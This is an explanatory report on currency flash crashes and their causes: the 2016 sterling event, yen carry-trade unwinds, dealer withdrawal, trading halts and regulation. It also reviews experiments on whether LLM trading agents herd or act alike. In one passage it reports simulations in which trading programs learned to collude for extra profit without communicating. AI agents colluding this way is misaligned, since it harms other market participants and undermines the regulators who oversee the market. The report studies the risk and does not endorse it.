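These figures allow a rough estimate of the feedback. Potential sales of £3.5 billion over a fall of almost 9% work out at about £0.4 billion per 1%, the value of m used earlier. In the first eight seconds, sterling fell 0.84% on trades of £252 million, which implies that λ was about 3.3. This estimate is too high, because Reuters Matching handled only part of the selling. If it handled half, λ was about 1.7, and an initial fall would roughly triple. At that level, a modest loss of buyers could have pushed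 the market past the limit.

*The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode*, by Bank of England staff (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018), found signs that price impact rose during the event. It used past trading to estimate that the observed imbalance between buyers and sellers should have lowered sterling by between 1.03% and 2.87%, depending on the model's settings. Sterling's 1.8% fall in the first 15 seconds is within that range, but the full fall was larger. The most likely explanation is that buyers withdrew, so each sale then moved the price further. Heavy selling on platforms outside the data could also explain some of the difference.

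Nobody has established who or what started the selling. The BIS investigators could not rule out a mistyped order or an attempt to push the price down, but they found little or no hard evidence of either. According to The Irish Times' *What caused October’s sterling flash crash?*, regulators had reportedly examined the activity of a Citi trader in Japan, and the bank said its trading operations had functioned appropriately.

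### Dealers leave together

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, collects reports of over-the-counter currency derivatives, mostly forward contracts. Unlike the records from Reuters Matching, these reports identify the kinds of firm involved. In *Flash Crash in an OTC Market*, Schroeder, Allan and colleagues (2018) compared the 21 minutes of the crash with the surrounding days.

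| | Normal | During the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of buying and then selling, in basis points | 0.54 | 32.11 |
| Trades between dealers, share of volume | 61% | 2% |
| Trades involving other financial firms, share of volume | 35% | 98% |

Dealers' own trading fell by 99%. The FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* (2018), a summary of the research, reports a fall from £32 million to £0.2 million a second, while the paper's table gives a normal level of about £37 million.

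Each dealer that withdrew gave the others a reason to withdraw too. A dealer that buys sterling from a client normally passes the risk on by selling to another dealer. During the crash, dealers traded £48 million with clients but only £15 million with one another, so they could hedge at most 31% of their client trades this way. A dealer that kept buying would have had to hold the sterling it couldn't sell on while the price fell.

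Hedge funds, asset managers and high-frequency traders took over much of the buying. These firms made more than six times as many purchases per second as usual, but each was much smaller, and their total value fell by two-thirds. Their share of the market rose only because dealers' trading fell even further. Schroeder and colleagues also found that trouble spread in both directions between derivatives and the spot market. The FCA estimates that this made spot liquidity 12% worse than it would otherwise have been.

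The dealers' withdrawal was probably less complete than it looks in the data, because the normal figures are averages over whole days, including busy London hours, while the crash happened around midnight. The number of trades involving dealers fell by only 9% for purchases and 22% for sales, which means many dealers kept trading, but in tiny amounts.

Dealers might also have left because they feared their customers knew more than they did. Schroeder and colleagues tested this by measuring which firms' trades had the most lasting effect on prices, and concluded that dealers were the best informed during the crash. But the margin of error around the estimate for dealers includes zero, so the test is weak evidence against this explanation. The collapse of trading between dealers is a more convincing reason.

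The roles were different in the Swiss franc shock of 2015. *HFTs and dealer banks*, an FCA paper on the spot market, finds that high-frequency traders withdrew almost completely while dealers stayed. Some firms kept trading in both episodes, but a regulator could not have relied on the same kind of firm each time.

### Two jumps in the yen

Flash events can also start from positions that many investors share. In a carry trade, an investor borrows a currency with a low interest rate, often the yen, and buys one with a higher rate. The investor earns the difference in interest but loses money if the yen rises. Closing the trade means buying yen, which pushes the yen up further and adds to the losses of everyone still holding the same position.

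On 3 January 2019 the yen rose 3% against the dollar in about 30 seconds. *The Recent Japanese Yen Flash Event* (2019), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, reports no significant news at that moment. Apple had lowered its sales forecast earlier in the hour, and the yen had risen modestly in an orderly market. Many Japanese retail investors held carry trades, and their brokers' liquidation programs probably closed some of them as losses grew. If a trader's deposit equals 4% of the position, a 3% rise in the yen uses up three-quarters of the deposit.

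The timing made matters worse because New York had closed, Tokyo had not opened, and Japanese banks were on holiday. Share and bond markets in both countries were also shut, so investors who wanted to reduce risk had to do it mainly through currencies. The spread on the dollar–yen rate widened from about 0.02 yen to between 1 and 3 yen. The RBA believes that some market-making algorithms switched off and that trend-following programs may have bought yen as it rose.

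About 30 seconds after the yen's jump, the Australian dollar began to fall and lost 3% against the US dollar within two minutes. Banks and institutions then decided to buy, according to the RBA's market contacts, and the steadier price may have prompted market-making algorithms to restart. Both currencies reversed about half of their moves within minutes, and spreads returned to normal within an hour.

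The unwinding of carry trades in August 2024 took days instead of seconds. The Bank of Japan had raised interest rates, and on 2 August the US published slightly disappointing employment figures. On 5 August Japan's TOPIX share index fell by 12% and the yen rose sharply. In *The market turbulence and carry trade unwind of August 2024*, BIS economists Aquilina, Lombardi and colleagues (2024) argue that the news was too modest to explain the size of the reaction, and they point to investors who had borrowed to bet on calm markets.

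Nobody knows exactly how large those bets were. Speculators' visible positions in yen futures came to about $14 billion, while a rough middle estimate of all yen-funded trades is $250 billion. A broader measure of yen lending reaches $500 billion but includes loans for other purposes. A program that used the futures data to judge how crowded the trade was would have measured only a small part of it.

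Rising margin requirements forced some investors to sell. Margin is the deposit an investor must keep against a position, and Japan's securities clearing house raised it by 60–80% for bets on rising share indices. For example, a hypothetical investor with $10 million of capital can hold a $100 million position when the margin is 10%. If the margin rises to 16%, the same capital supports only $62.5 million. If the position has also lost 3%, the investor's remaining $7 million supports only about $44 million. The investor must then sell more than half of the position, regardless of where they expect prices to go.

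### Models, positions and risk limits

Trading systems acted together in these episodes for three reasons, which call for different remedies. One is that similar models turn the same data into the same orders. In August 2024, for example, many trend-following funds had bet against the yen while it was falling, then probably switched to buying it after the trend turned in July. Their purchases added to the yen's rise. More variety in how firms build and train their models would reduce this risk.

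Variety in how funds choose trades would help less when they hold similar positions. One fund may borrow yen because a neural network recommends it and another because its manager likes the interest-rate gap, but both lose money when the yen rises and may have to buy it back at the same time. BIS's *Hedge fund exposure to the carry trade*, an analysis of more than 9,000 funds, finds that before August 2024 hedge fund returns had become more sensitive to returns on carry trades. This suggests that the positions were crowded, with many investors holding the same bet, though returns can move together even when holdings differ.

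Similar risk limits can make firms act at the same time even when their forecasts and positions differ. Suppose one market-maker holds too much sterling and another has sold more than it owned. They would gain from opposite price moves, but if both stop quoting when volatility reaches the same level, other traders lose two sources of prices at once. A margin increase similarly forces investors to reduce positions, whatever price move they expect.

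In the sterling event, dealers' option positions and clients' stop-loss orders produced much of the potential selling, and limits on how much risk dealers would take reduced the buying. Crowded bets by speculators were not the main problem, because most speculators had already bet on a fall in the pound and would have had to buy it to close those bets. The yen's jump in 2019 had more to do with shared positions, and in 2024 all three causes probably contributed.

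The evidence for these distinctions is indirect, because trading records rarely show why a program placed an order. The causes also reinforce one another. Similar models lead firms into similar positions, and losses on those positions then push the firms towards their limits at the same time. Researchers cannot tell from correlated orders alone which cause came first.

### How much harm these events do

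Most flash events in currencies have ended quickly. Sterling recovered about three-quarters of its fall within 13 minutes, and the BIS investigators found that no financial institution large enough to threaten the wider system had material losses. UK government bonds moved in an orderly way when trading opened, and sterling spreads were close to normal by the following week. The New Zealand dollar fell about 10% against the yen in two minutes in August 2015 and recovered almost completely within 35 minutes. The South African rand fell about 8% in ten minutes in January 2016 and regained three-quarters of that within four hours.

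In 2024 the recovery took longer, but authorities did not have to intervene. Aquilina and colleagues report that US shares regained their 5 August losses by the end of that week. Currency moves were not unusually large compared with earlier carry-trade collapses.

Some people who trade at the worst moment lose money even if the price recovers. If a stop-loss order to sell £1 million at $1.24 went through at $1.16, the investor received $80,000 less than expected and no longer owned the pounds when they rebounded. Sports Direct, a British retailer, lost £15 million in the pound's flash crash, or about 5% of its net profit, according to BSI Economics' *Analysis of the flash crash that hit the British pound*. After the yen jumped in 2019, some clients of Japanese brokers owed more than their deposits. The brokers had to decide whether to pursue them for the money, according to Finance Magnates'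 *Japanese Brokers Face $8.6m Loss Due to January Flash Crash*.

Market participants can disagree even about the lowest price reached. Some derivatives pay out depending on whether a currency has reached a certain level, but the spot market has no official record of highs and lows. After the sterling event, some firms cancelled trades or revised their prices. Market participants told the BIS investigators that they did not feel able to agree on a common low because they feared breaking competition rules.

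More frequent or longer events could do more damage. The BIS investigators warn that market-makers might charge more for trading, and that companies might hedge less if a few seconds of strange prices could trigger their contracts. Some retail platforms demanded larger deposits for sterling trades in the weeks after October 2016. An event would also spread further if it began while share and bond markets were open and investors had borrowed heavily, because losses in one market could force sales in another. In August 2024 bitcoin and ether fell by up to 20%, possibly because investors sold them to meet margin calls elsewhere. Aquilina and colleagues judged that only some of the yen-funded trades had been closed and investors were already rebuilding others.

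Policy news can easily come when trading is thin. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds face yen volatility as Japan holiday thins trading* (2026) describes a three-day market holiday in Japan that began just after the Bank of Japan raised interest rates.

A price move caused by a real political shock may also be harder to reverse than a flash event without news. Buyers help to end a fall when they are confident that the price is too low. On 7 October 2016, a trader could reason that nothing had happened to make sterling worth 9% less than a minute earlier. In January 2015, after the Swiss National Bank abandoned its cap on the franc, traders could not use the earlier price as a guide.

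## Whether AI trading agents behave alike

Separate trading systems sometimes place the same orders because their models are similar. Large language models (LLMs) could make this more common, since hundreds of firms can rent the same model from one supplier. An LLM agent is an LLM set up to make decisions and take actions, such as placing trades. Many such agents could steady or destabilise a currency market, depending on how they respond to news and to one another.

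### How much trading AI does now

Few firms let AI trade on its own. In *Agents of change*, a speech given as deputy governor of the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but warned that this could change quickly. Breeden relied on *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body. According to the review, AI mainly supplies inputs, such as price forecasts, to larger trading systems that people supervise. The FMSB knew of no firm using generative AI to trade directly, but it gave no figures and drew on discussions with its own members, who have an interest in avoiding new rules.

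In October 2026, the Bank of England published *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the FCA. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 80% of firms answering the full survey used agents to support decisions that people controlled. Some 46% had agents that could act within set limits, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These percentages cover all uses of agents by financial firms, so they overstate how many use agents for trading.

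Fewer than 10% of surveyed firms expected to let agents execute trades within a year, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Only about 100 firms, all regulated in Britain, completed the full survey, and they described their own practices. The summary reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades. Human traders also expect to keep their jobs for a while, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, according to St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026).

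However, AI could make firms trade alike long before it trades on its own. FMSB describes a hypothetical currency dealer whose LLMs turn news, central bank data and analysts' reports into signals. Other models use these signals to predict prices. Adaptive algorithms then adjust the dealer's quotes, and some of them learn by trial and error. The LLMs are too slow to set prices directly, but if several dealers used the same LLM, one misread headline could affect all their quotes.

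The British survey suggests that firms depend on shared suppliers. Outside companies provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. Two firms can rent computers from the same supplier but run different models, so these figures measure dependence better than similarity.

### An experiment on herding

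Researchers have tested how AI investors behave, but mostly with shares, funds or invented assets. None of the experiments below involves LLM agents trading currencies on political news.

Herding means following other traders' actions instead of one's own information. In the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested LLMs for herding by repeating Cipriani and Guarino's 2009 experiment. The original participants were 32 finance professionals in London.

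In each round, eight traders trade an asset worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader sees the price and all earlier trades, and gets a private signal, good or bad, that is right 70% of the time. Before learning their signals, all traders state what they would do for each possible signal. A computer then picks one of them to trade, and the price adjusts.

In one version of the market, the price fully reflects the information in each trade, so traders do best by following their own signals. In the other, the price-setter assumes there is only a 15% chance that traders have any information, so the price moves too little. After two purchases, it is only about 58. A trader who assumes that the earlier buyers followed their signals should value the asset at about 69, even with a bad signal, so buying is profitable.

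Hansen and Lee replaced the people with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. The table shows the average for the four models. In the few remaining decisions, people mistakenly bought on a bad signal or sold on a good one.

| Decision | People, full price adjustment | AI, full price adjustment | People, slow price adjustment | AI, slow price adjustment |
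|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follow one signal, don't trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Make the same trade whatever the signal | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Don't trade whatever the signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |

In an information cascade, a trader makes the same trade whatever the signal, so the trade no longer reveals what the trader knows. Hansen and Lee put the human rate at around 20%, which fits the first market better than the second. The models behind the AI average also differed widely. With full price adjustment, Llama 3 followed its signal in 98% of decisions and Claude 3.5 in only 37%. Claude 3.7, the most advanced of the four, fell into cascades almost as often as people did (17.7%).

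All the AI cascades went against the crowd. In one round, sales had pushed the price down to 15.52, and two agents chose to buy even if their signal was bad. One explained that a bad signal still left a 30% chance that the asset was worth 100, so it was worth 30. But the price already reflected what earlier sellers knew, and combining that with another bad signal gives a value of about 7.

The models avoided herding partly because they didn't use useful information. When prices adjusted slowly, herding would have been the better choice in 37% of their decisions, but they never herded. After Hansen and Lee told them when herding would be profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Tuning an agent for profit might therefore make it herd more, although firms in real markets aren't told when herding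 will be profitable.

Another test changed the colours of the signals. Switching from white for good and blue for bad to green for good and red for bad made little difference. But when red meant good and green meant bad, a quarter of all decisions were errors, because Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong. Llama 3 also sometimes bought on a green signal despite the instructions, while Claude 3.7 performed as before.

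The usual effect of political news on a currency can reverse in a similar way. Reassuring news lifted the dollar in April 2025 but weakened it in June 2026. An LLM that relied on the old association would trade in the wrong direction, and so would copies of it at other firms. Newer models may cope better, as Claude 3.7 did in the experiment, but the instructions there stated what each colour meant. A currency trader has to work out without being told that the market's response to good news has changed.

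### Trading alike without herding

Low herding does not rule out common-model risk, because agents that ignore one another can still trade alike. In one round of the experiment, when the price was 30, every Claude 3.5 agent decided not to trade on a bad signal. Each had independently made the same calculation, which put the asset's value at exactly 30.

The design also gave each agent its own signal, so agents that followed their signals often traded differently. Eight traders with independent signals that are each wrong 30% of the time will all get a wrong signal about once in 15,000 rounds, but if they share one such signal, this will happen in 30% of rounds. A political headline is closer to a shared signal, and agents that follow it will trade the same way.

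A simple formula shows how a shared model increases correlation. Suppose each firm's order depends on a reading of the news that all firms share, with standard deviation c, and on a judgement of its own, with standard deviation u. The correlation between two firms' orders is then

c² ÷ (c² + u²)

If c is 1 and u is 2, the correlation is 0.2. If the firms adopt the same LLM and u falls to 1, the correlation rises to 0.5. By the earlier calculation for correlated orders, the combined orders of 100 firms would be over 50% larger if each firm's typical order stayed the same size.

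Giving agents different instructions might restore some variety. Hansen and Lee told agents to act as an ordinary person swayed by greed and fear, a professional trader or an automated adviser. The results hardly changed, and the agents' written reasoning didn't reflect these roles. In contrast, Bhagwat and co-authors (2025) found that LLMs playing different investors disagreed about company news, and that their disagreement correlated with unusual trading volume. Instructions may matter more when news is open to interpretation than when arithmetic gives the answer. Political news is usually open to interpretation, but nobody has run the equivalent test on it.

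Other studies that Hansen and Lee cite suggest that AI agents behave alike. Del Rio-Chanona and co-authors (2025) found that LLMs' answers varied less than people's in experiments on price expectations. Lee and co-authors (2025) found that LLMs tended to prefer large companies' shares and contrarian strategies. If many firms' agents shared the same preference, they could build up similar positions even without news. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, has raised concerns about traders using a small group of models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

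Agents that learn by trial and error can also affect one another. FMSB gives a hypothetical example in which two dealers use such agents to quote prices for corporate bonds. If the agents have similar designs, both may withdraw at the same time. An agent may also mistake a price move it caused for news, and trade further in the same direction. In simulations by Dou and co-authors (2025), trading programs learned to coordinate for extra profit without communicating, which is collusion rather than herding or common-model risk. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, sees collusion as a risk alongside greater volatility and a loss of liquidity.

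### Deciding whether to leave a fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, an ECB working paper, studied a decision that depends on what others do. A fund has 50 investors, and 30 of them can either take out 1 unit each now or stay. The fund must sell assets at a loss to repay those who leave. If W investors leave, each investor who stays receives

2θ × (50 − 1.25W) ÷ (50 − W)

where θ measures the fund's strength on a scale from 0 to 1. If θ is below 0.5, leaving is always best, and if it is above about 0.76, staying is always best. In between, the right choice depends on the others. At θ = 0.6, an investor who stays receives 1.2 if nobody leaves but only 0.79 if the other 29 do.

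The researchers compared two kinds of AI investor. One used Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning, and practised over 500,000 rounds. The other used the language model DeepSeek R1, which received a description of the game and reasoned about it in a separate request for each investor.

| Condition | Q-learning investors | LLM investors |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows θ | All leave below one level of θ and all stay above it | Agree when the fund is clearly weak or strong, but split in between |
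| The fund may also default | Leave too often, even when the fund is strong | Hardly affected |
| Each sees only a rough private estimate of θ | Some keep leaving unnecessarily | Mostly leave below the level that theory predicts |

The possible default did not change the average payoff. The fund paid its full return with probability θ and otherwise paid nothing. But a run of defaults can make a program that learns from experience undervalue staying. At θ = 0.8, with nobody else leaving, staying is worth 1.6 on average. The Q-learning program moves its estimate 10% of the way towards each new result, so five defaults in a row lower the estimate from 1.6 to 0.94, below the 1 that leaving pays. Late in training the program seldom experiments, so it may not try staying again and correct the estimate. Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, a term for overreacting to bad experiences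 by avoiding similar situations.

The LLM investors disagreed even though they used the same model, received the same instructions and ran on a setting that minimises randomness. In their written reasoning, they made different guesses about what other investors would do. The Claude 3.5 agents, by contrast, all refused to trade. This suggests that copies of a model agree when a calculation settles the matter and may diverge when they must guess at others' behaviour. This reading is tentative because it compares two experiments that used different models, and Anand and colleagues ran their LLM test only three times.

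The game has the same structure as an attack on a fixed exchange rate, in which selling the currency is profitable only if enough other traders sell too. Anand and colleagues cite a study by Yang (2024) in which Q-learning programs could set off such an attack. It is the closest of these experiments to currency trading, but it had only two traders and did not use language models.

### Simulated markets

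Henning and co-authors (2025) gave LLM agents cash, a risky asset and full information about expected dividends and interest rates, then let them trade with one another. The agents tended to keep the price close to the asset's underlying value, which suggests they would produce fewer bubbles than people. However, they could calculate that value from the information they received. A currency has no agreed underlying value, and after a political shock even its approximate value may be unclear.

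Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated stock market that anyone can use and adapt. Its LLM agents trade alongside momentum traders, market-makers, contrarians and value investors, who buy stocks that look cheap. Researchers can change one condition at a time and see how prices respond. Gao and co-authors (2024) found that a varied group of LLM investors produced price patterns like those of real markets, but the researchers chose how varied the group was. In a real market, variety depends on which models firms buy and how they use them. How varied the agents will be is the main uncertainty about the risk that firms using the same model will trade alike.

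### Whether AI would make crises worse

Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue in *AI Financial Crises* (2024) that AI will probably make future crises more intense because it responds quickly to shocks. As an invented example, suppose bad political news makes investors want to sell £1 billion, and buyers arrive at a rate of £50 million a minute. If the selling takes 20 minutes, the buyers can absorb it all. If AI agents sell everything in the first minute, dealers must buy the remaining £950 million or the price must fall until others step in. That fall can then trigger stop-loss orders and option hedging.

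In later work, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) add that AI processes information better and relies on common data, which makes the change from calm to crisis more abrupt. The fund game shows how this could happen. When investors have private estimates of the fund's strength, theory predicts that close to the critical level

share who leave = (critical level − θ + e) ÷ 2e

where e is the largest possible error in an estimate. If e is 0.1, a fall of 0.05 in θ raises the share who leave by 25 percentage points. If better data cut e to 0.025, the same fall can take the share from zero to 100%. More accurate investors need not be more nervous, but they reach the point of leaving at nearly the same time.

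The opposing argument is that AI agents are steadier than people. Hansen and Lee suggest that agents that ignore the crowd would cause fewer bubbles and less extreme price moves. The LLM investors in the fund game also did not overreact to defaults that left the average payoff unchanged. In a flash event, agents that buy from panicking sellers could stop the fall in prices.

The two sides partly disagree about what kind of shock to expect. When a price falls without news, an agent that ignores other traders' sales is likely to buy at a good price. When the sales reflect real information, as after the Swiss National Bank abandoned its cap, the same agent keeps buying a currency that is still losing value. Its losses may then force it to sell. The experiments cannot show which effect would be larger, because they leave out borrowing, loss limits and dealers who withdraw. They also do not vary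 agents' reaction speed, which is central to Danielsson and Uthemann's argument.

### Project Logos

Central banks have begun to study these questions. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated financial market in which LLM agents act as portfolio managers. BIS launched the project in June 2026 with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank.

Researchers will mainly compare managers that follow fixed rules with managers that use LLMs, under the same controlled conditions. They will observe how the LLM agents interpret information, divide money among investments and respond to constraints over time. They also want to know which conditions make the agents' decisions more or less correlated. According to a poster for BIS's *Project Logos*, they also aim to examine whether agents amplify market moves under stress and to test ways of influencing their behaviour. Breeden suggests that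 such work could explore whether agents' objectives should include public policy goals, and whether markets need kill switches.

BIS plans to produce a working prototype and a report. Its June description gives no results, and Business Quarter still described the project as under way in late November 2026. BIS has not said which models the agents use, whether they will trade currencies, or whether the simulated shocks will include political news.

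## Trading halts, firm controls and official oversight

Firms can stop their own trading programs, and an exchange can pause its own market, but nobody can halt currency trading as a whole.

### Controls inside the firm

Some controls check each order before it leaves the firm. Others watch the program's results or its connection to the market.

| Control | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
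| Order-size limit (a "fat-finger" control) | An order is larger than a set amount | The software rejects the order |
| Price collar | An order's price is too far from the latest market price | The software rejects the order |
| Message limit | The program sends too many orders in a short time | The software blocks further orders |
| Loss limit | Losses reach a set amount | The program stops trading |
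| Cancel-on-disconnect | The firm loses its connection to a platform | The platform cancels the firm's waiting orders |
| Kill switch | A person or an automatic rule detects a serious problem | The firm cancels all waiting orders and blocks new ones |

The US futures regulator's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (CFTC, 2021) lists several of these among the tools that exchanges and traders have adopted.

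The controls are better at catching faulty software than at handling a political shock. A collar that rejects any order more than 1% from the latest price stops a program from selling into a sudden gap. But because the collar moves with the market, a fall of 29%, the size of the euro's fall against the Swiss franc in 2015, could pass through it in 35 small steps. A kill switch leaves the firm with whatever it already holds, so a person still has to decide whether to sell. If a program has bought €50 million and the euro then falls by 10%, the firm loses €5 million even if someone pressed the switch as the fall began.

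Under European Union (EU) law on algorithmic trading, a person designated by senior management must approve a program before its release. If a limit blocks an order, the trader can send it only after the risk department has checked it and a designated person has authorised it.

Firms test new programs away from the live market, then usually release them with small limits. Exchanges also run conformance tests, which the futures industry's trade association includes in its best practices (FIA, 2024). These tests check that a program exchanges messages with the platform correctly, not that its trades make sense. EU rules also require a stress test at twice the highest volume of messages and trades that the firm handled in the previous six months. The stress test measures capacity and is easier to pass after six quiet months.

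An algorithm's trading decisions are harder to test because a firm can only test for conditions it has thought of. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warns that neural networks can behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike their training data.

### Restarting

Sterling took 38 seconds to reach its low on 7 October 2016, too little time for a manager to decide whether to stop a program. Firms therefore let software make that decision. BIS found that firms' halts that night lasted between two and 30 minutes. Some programs restarted by themselves once conditions had stabilised, but many needed a manager's approval to restart. Sterling had settled within 13 minutes, so a program that stayed off for 30 minutes missed the whole recovery.

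The people on duty may not be the best placed to decide. According to the BIS, some firms' overnight staff had less experience of trading sterling, lower risk limits and less knowledge of which algorithms suited the conditions. Some traders also held back because they worried that trading far from earlier prices could break conduct rules.

An automatic restart is faster but can bring a program back while the price is still falling. It can also fail to happen if each program waits until it receives enough prices from other firms, because they may all wait for one another.

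### How the CME pauses trading

The CME protects its currency futures in several ways. Price bands reject orders too far from the last price, much like a firm's own collar. Velocity logic pauses the market after a very fast move. FIA (2025) gives the example of crude oil, with thresholds of $0.50 in a millisecond and $1.50 in a second.

During such a pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but nothing trades. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* explains that the exchange works out the price at which the market would reopen. If that price is outside an allowed range, the pause continues for another interval.

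In 2016 the CME also had daily price limits, set above and below the previous day's closing price. Sterling futures went through the whole sequence on 7 October.

| London time | What happened to sterling futures |
|---|---|
| 00:07:15 | A sharp move within two seconds causes a 10-second pause |
| 00:07:29 | The price reaches its daily limit of $1.2217. Trading can continue, but not below that price, and a two-minute monitoring period begins |
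| 00:09:29 | The price is still at the limit, so a two-minute halt begins |
| 00:11:29 | Trading resumes with a lower limit |
| 00:11:57 | Another sharp move causes a second 10-second pause |

In the 292 seconds from the start of the first pause to the end of the second, futures traded freely for only 32 seconds. For 120 seconds they could trade only at or above the limit, and for the remaining 140 seconds they could not trade at all.

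The CME no longer uses this sequence for currencies. CME Group's *Amendments to CME, CBOT, NYMEX and COMEX Rule 589* (2021) introduced rolling limits for sterling, the euro, the yen, the Swiss franc and five other currencies from 12 July 2021. CME (2022) extended them to all its other currency futures from 2 May 2022. The limits are now

lower limit = highest price in the past hour − v

upper limit = lowest price in the past hour + v

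where v is a set percentage of the previous day's closing price. When the main contract crosses a limit, a two-minute halt begins at once. CME Group states that there is no monitoring period, and that the one-hour window starts again when trading resumes. Near the daily close, the halt lasts only five seconds. The number of halts in a day has no maximum.

Suppose, for illustration, that v is 4% and sterling is trating at $1.26. The lower limit is then about $1.21. In October 2016, sterling fell that far in about half a minute. Under the new rule, futures trading would have halted immediately for two minutes, instead of spending two minutes stuck at a limit and two more halted. But if sterling fell by 3% an hour for three hours, no halt would occur. Rolling limits therefore target flash events and do little about a slide that lasts for days, like the dollar's in April 2025.

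Most halts are automatic, but staff at the CME's Global Command Center can change the limits. According to AMP Futures' *CME Emergency Actions*, they did so on 22 June 2016, the day before the Brexit referendum, because they expected volatile trading. They could act beforehand only because they knew the date of the vote.

Exchange staff can adjust or cancel trades made at prices far from fair value. Under CME Group's rules, a trader has eight minutes to request a review by telephone. Staff can refuse a review when markets are volatile or significant news has just come out. A firm whose program sells at a terrible price after a political announcement therefore can't count on the exchange to undo the trade.

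### When the old price is wrong

The CME introduced price limits on currency futures on 22 December 2014. CME's *FX Product Chapter Rule Amendments for Special Price Fluctuation Limits* (2014) gives their aim as protecting the market from large price moves when liquidity is poor. The limits had been in place for less than four weeks when the Swiss National Bank abandoned its cap on the franc.

The franc's value had changed, but CME's price limits held futures close to the old price while the spot price kept moving. FX Markets' *CME price limits caught out by Swiss franc surge* reports that the two prices diverged wildly and that the limits may have added to the disruption. On 20 January 2015, a CME panel took emergency action that let staff widen or remove the limits and decide whether to observe a halt, according to LeapRate.

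A price limit works well when the old price is still roughly right, as it was for sterling in October 2016. After a real political shock, it delays the move to a new price. In the first few seconds, neither software nor staff may be able to distinguish the two cases.

### What one venue's halt did to sterling

The CME handles only a small share of sterling trading, but some market-making algorithms use its prices to set their quotes elsewhere and hedge with its futures. A halt there can make those algorithms widen or withdraw their quotes on many other venues while the selling continues.

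BIS found that sterling had been falling for 12 seconds when the first pause began, so the pause did not start the fall. Spreads in the spot market widened sharply when the pause began, but sterling had just dropped by two cents, which would have widened spreads anyway, and BIS could not separate the two effects. It concluded only that the halts "may have further amplified" the disruption. Its trading data were anonymous, so it could not check whether the firms that lost the CME's prices were the ones that stopped quoting.

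The timing of the rebound suggests that the spot market could start to recover without a working futures market. Between 00:08 and 00:09, sterling rebounded to between $1.20 and $1.22 in spot trading, while futures still could not trade below $1.2217. However, large trades remained unusually expensive until nearly 00:20, several minutes after the last halt.

On 15 October 2014, US Treasury yields fell and rebounded sharply within minutes. The CME did not halt Treasury futures, and spreads stayed fairly narrow. The absence of a halt may not be the reason, because the Treasury event happened at a busy time of day and the sterling event at a very quiet one. The BIS also suspects that partial halts made things worse on 24 August 2015, when US share prices fell sharply and only some venues had circuit breakers.

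### Could the whole market stop?

A halt that covered every venue would avoid the problem of selling that continues elsewhere.

| Arrangement | Possible benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| No halt | Hedgers can keep trading, and every venue keeps supplying prices | Automatic selling continues until it runs out or buyers return |
| Halt on one venue | Traders there have time to check the news and their software | Selling continues elsewhere, and other venues lose a source of prices |
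| Market-wide halt | Selling stops everywhere while buyers gather | Nobody can hedge, and venues in many countries must act together |

American stock markets have a coordinated system of trading halts. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* explains that stock futures pause with the stock market when it falls by 7% or 13%, and close for the day when it falls by 20%. A single index triggers the halts, and all the exchanges are in one country.

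In 2016, spot currencies traded around the clock in several countries, on 60 or 70 platforms and directly between dealers. A market-wide halt would require agreement on the price that triggers it, but after the sterling event market participants could not agree on how low the pound had gone. Every major financial centre would also have to take part. A platform that stayed out would attract all the trading during a halt, so each platform has a reason to stay out.

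Even a perfect market-wide halt might achieve little if it were short. In the earlier example, AI agents want to sell £1 billion at once and buyers arrive at a rate of £50 million a minute. A two-minute halt brings in another £100 million of buyers, which leaves dealers to absorb £850 million instead of £950 million. To do much better, the halt must make buyers arrive faster, such as by giving them time to confirm that a headline is false. After a real political shock, the same two minutes may bring in more sellers.

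Halts also block people who need to trade. Suppose a dealer needs to sell £100 million to hedge options it has sold, and sterling is trading at $1.24. If a halt begins before the dealer can sell and sterling reopens 3% lower, the dealer receives about $3.7 million less. Without the halt, the dealer might have sold at once, or joined a rush of selling and got an even worse price.

Traders who see a halt coming may hurry to sell before it begins, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect, and it may have occurred in China. In January 2016 the country's stock market introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and closure for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January shares fell by 5% within 15 minutes of the opening. When trading resumed, the loss reached 7% in about a minute. The authorities suspended the system that evening. Share prices were already falling for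 other reasons, so the episode does not prove that the halts caused the rush. Currency traders, by contrast, could use other venues unless the halt covered them all.

### Which rules reach spot trading

Most of the binding rules on trading algorithms cover derivatives and shares, but not spot currency trades.

| Rules | Binding? | Do they cover spot currency trades? |
|---|---|---|
| FX Global Code | No | Yes |
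| EU law on algorithmic trading, and the British version | Yes | No |
| Bank of England supervisors' expectations for banks | Not law, but supervisors can press banks to comply | Yes |
| US principles for electronic trading | Yes, for futures exchanges | No |

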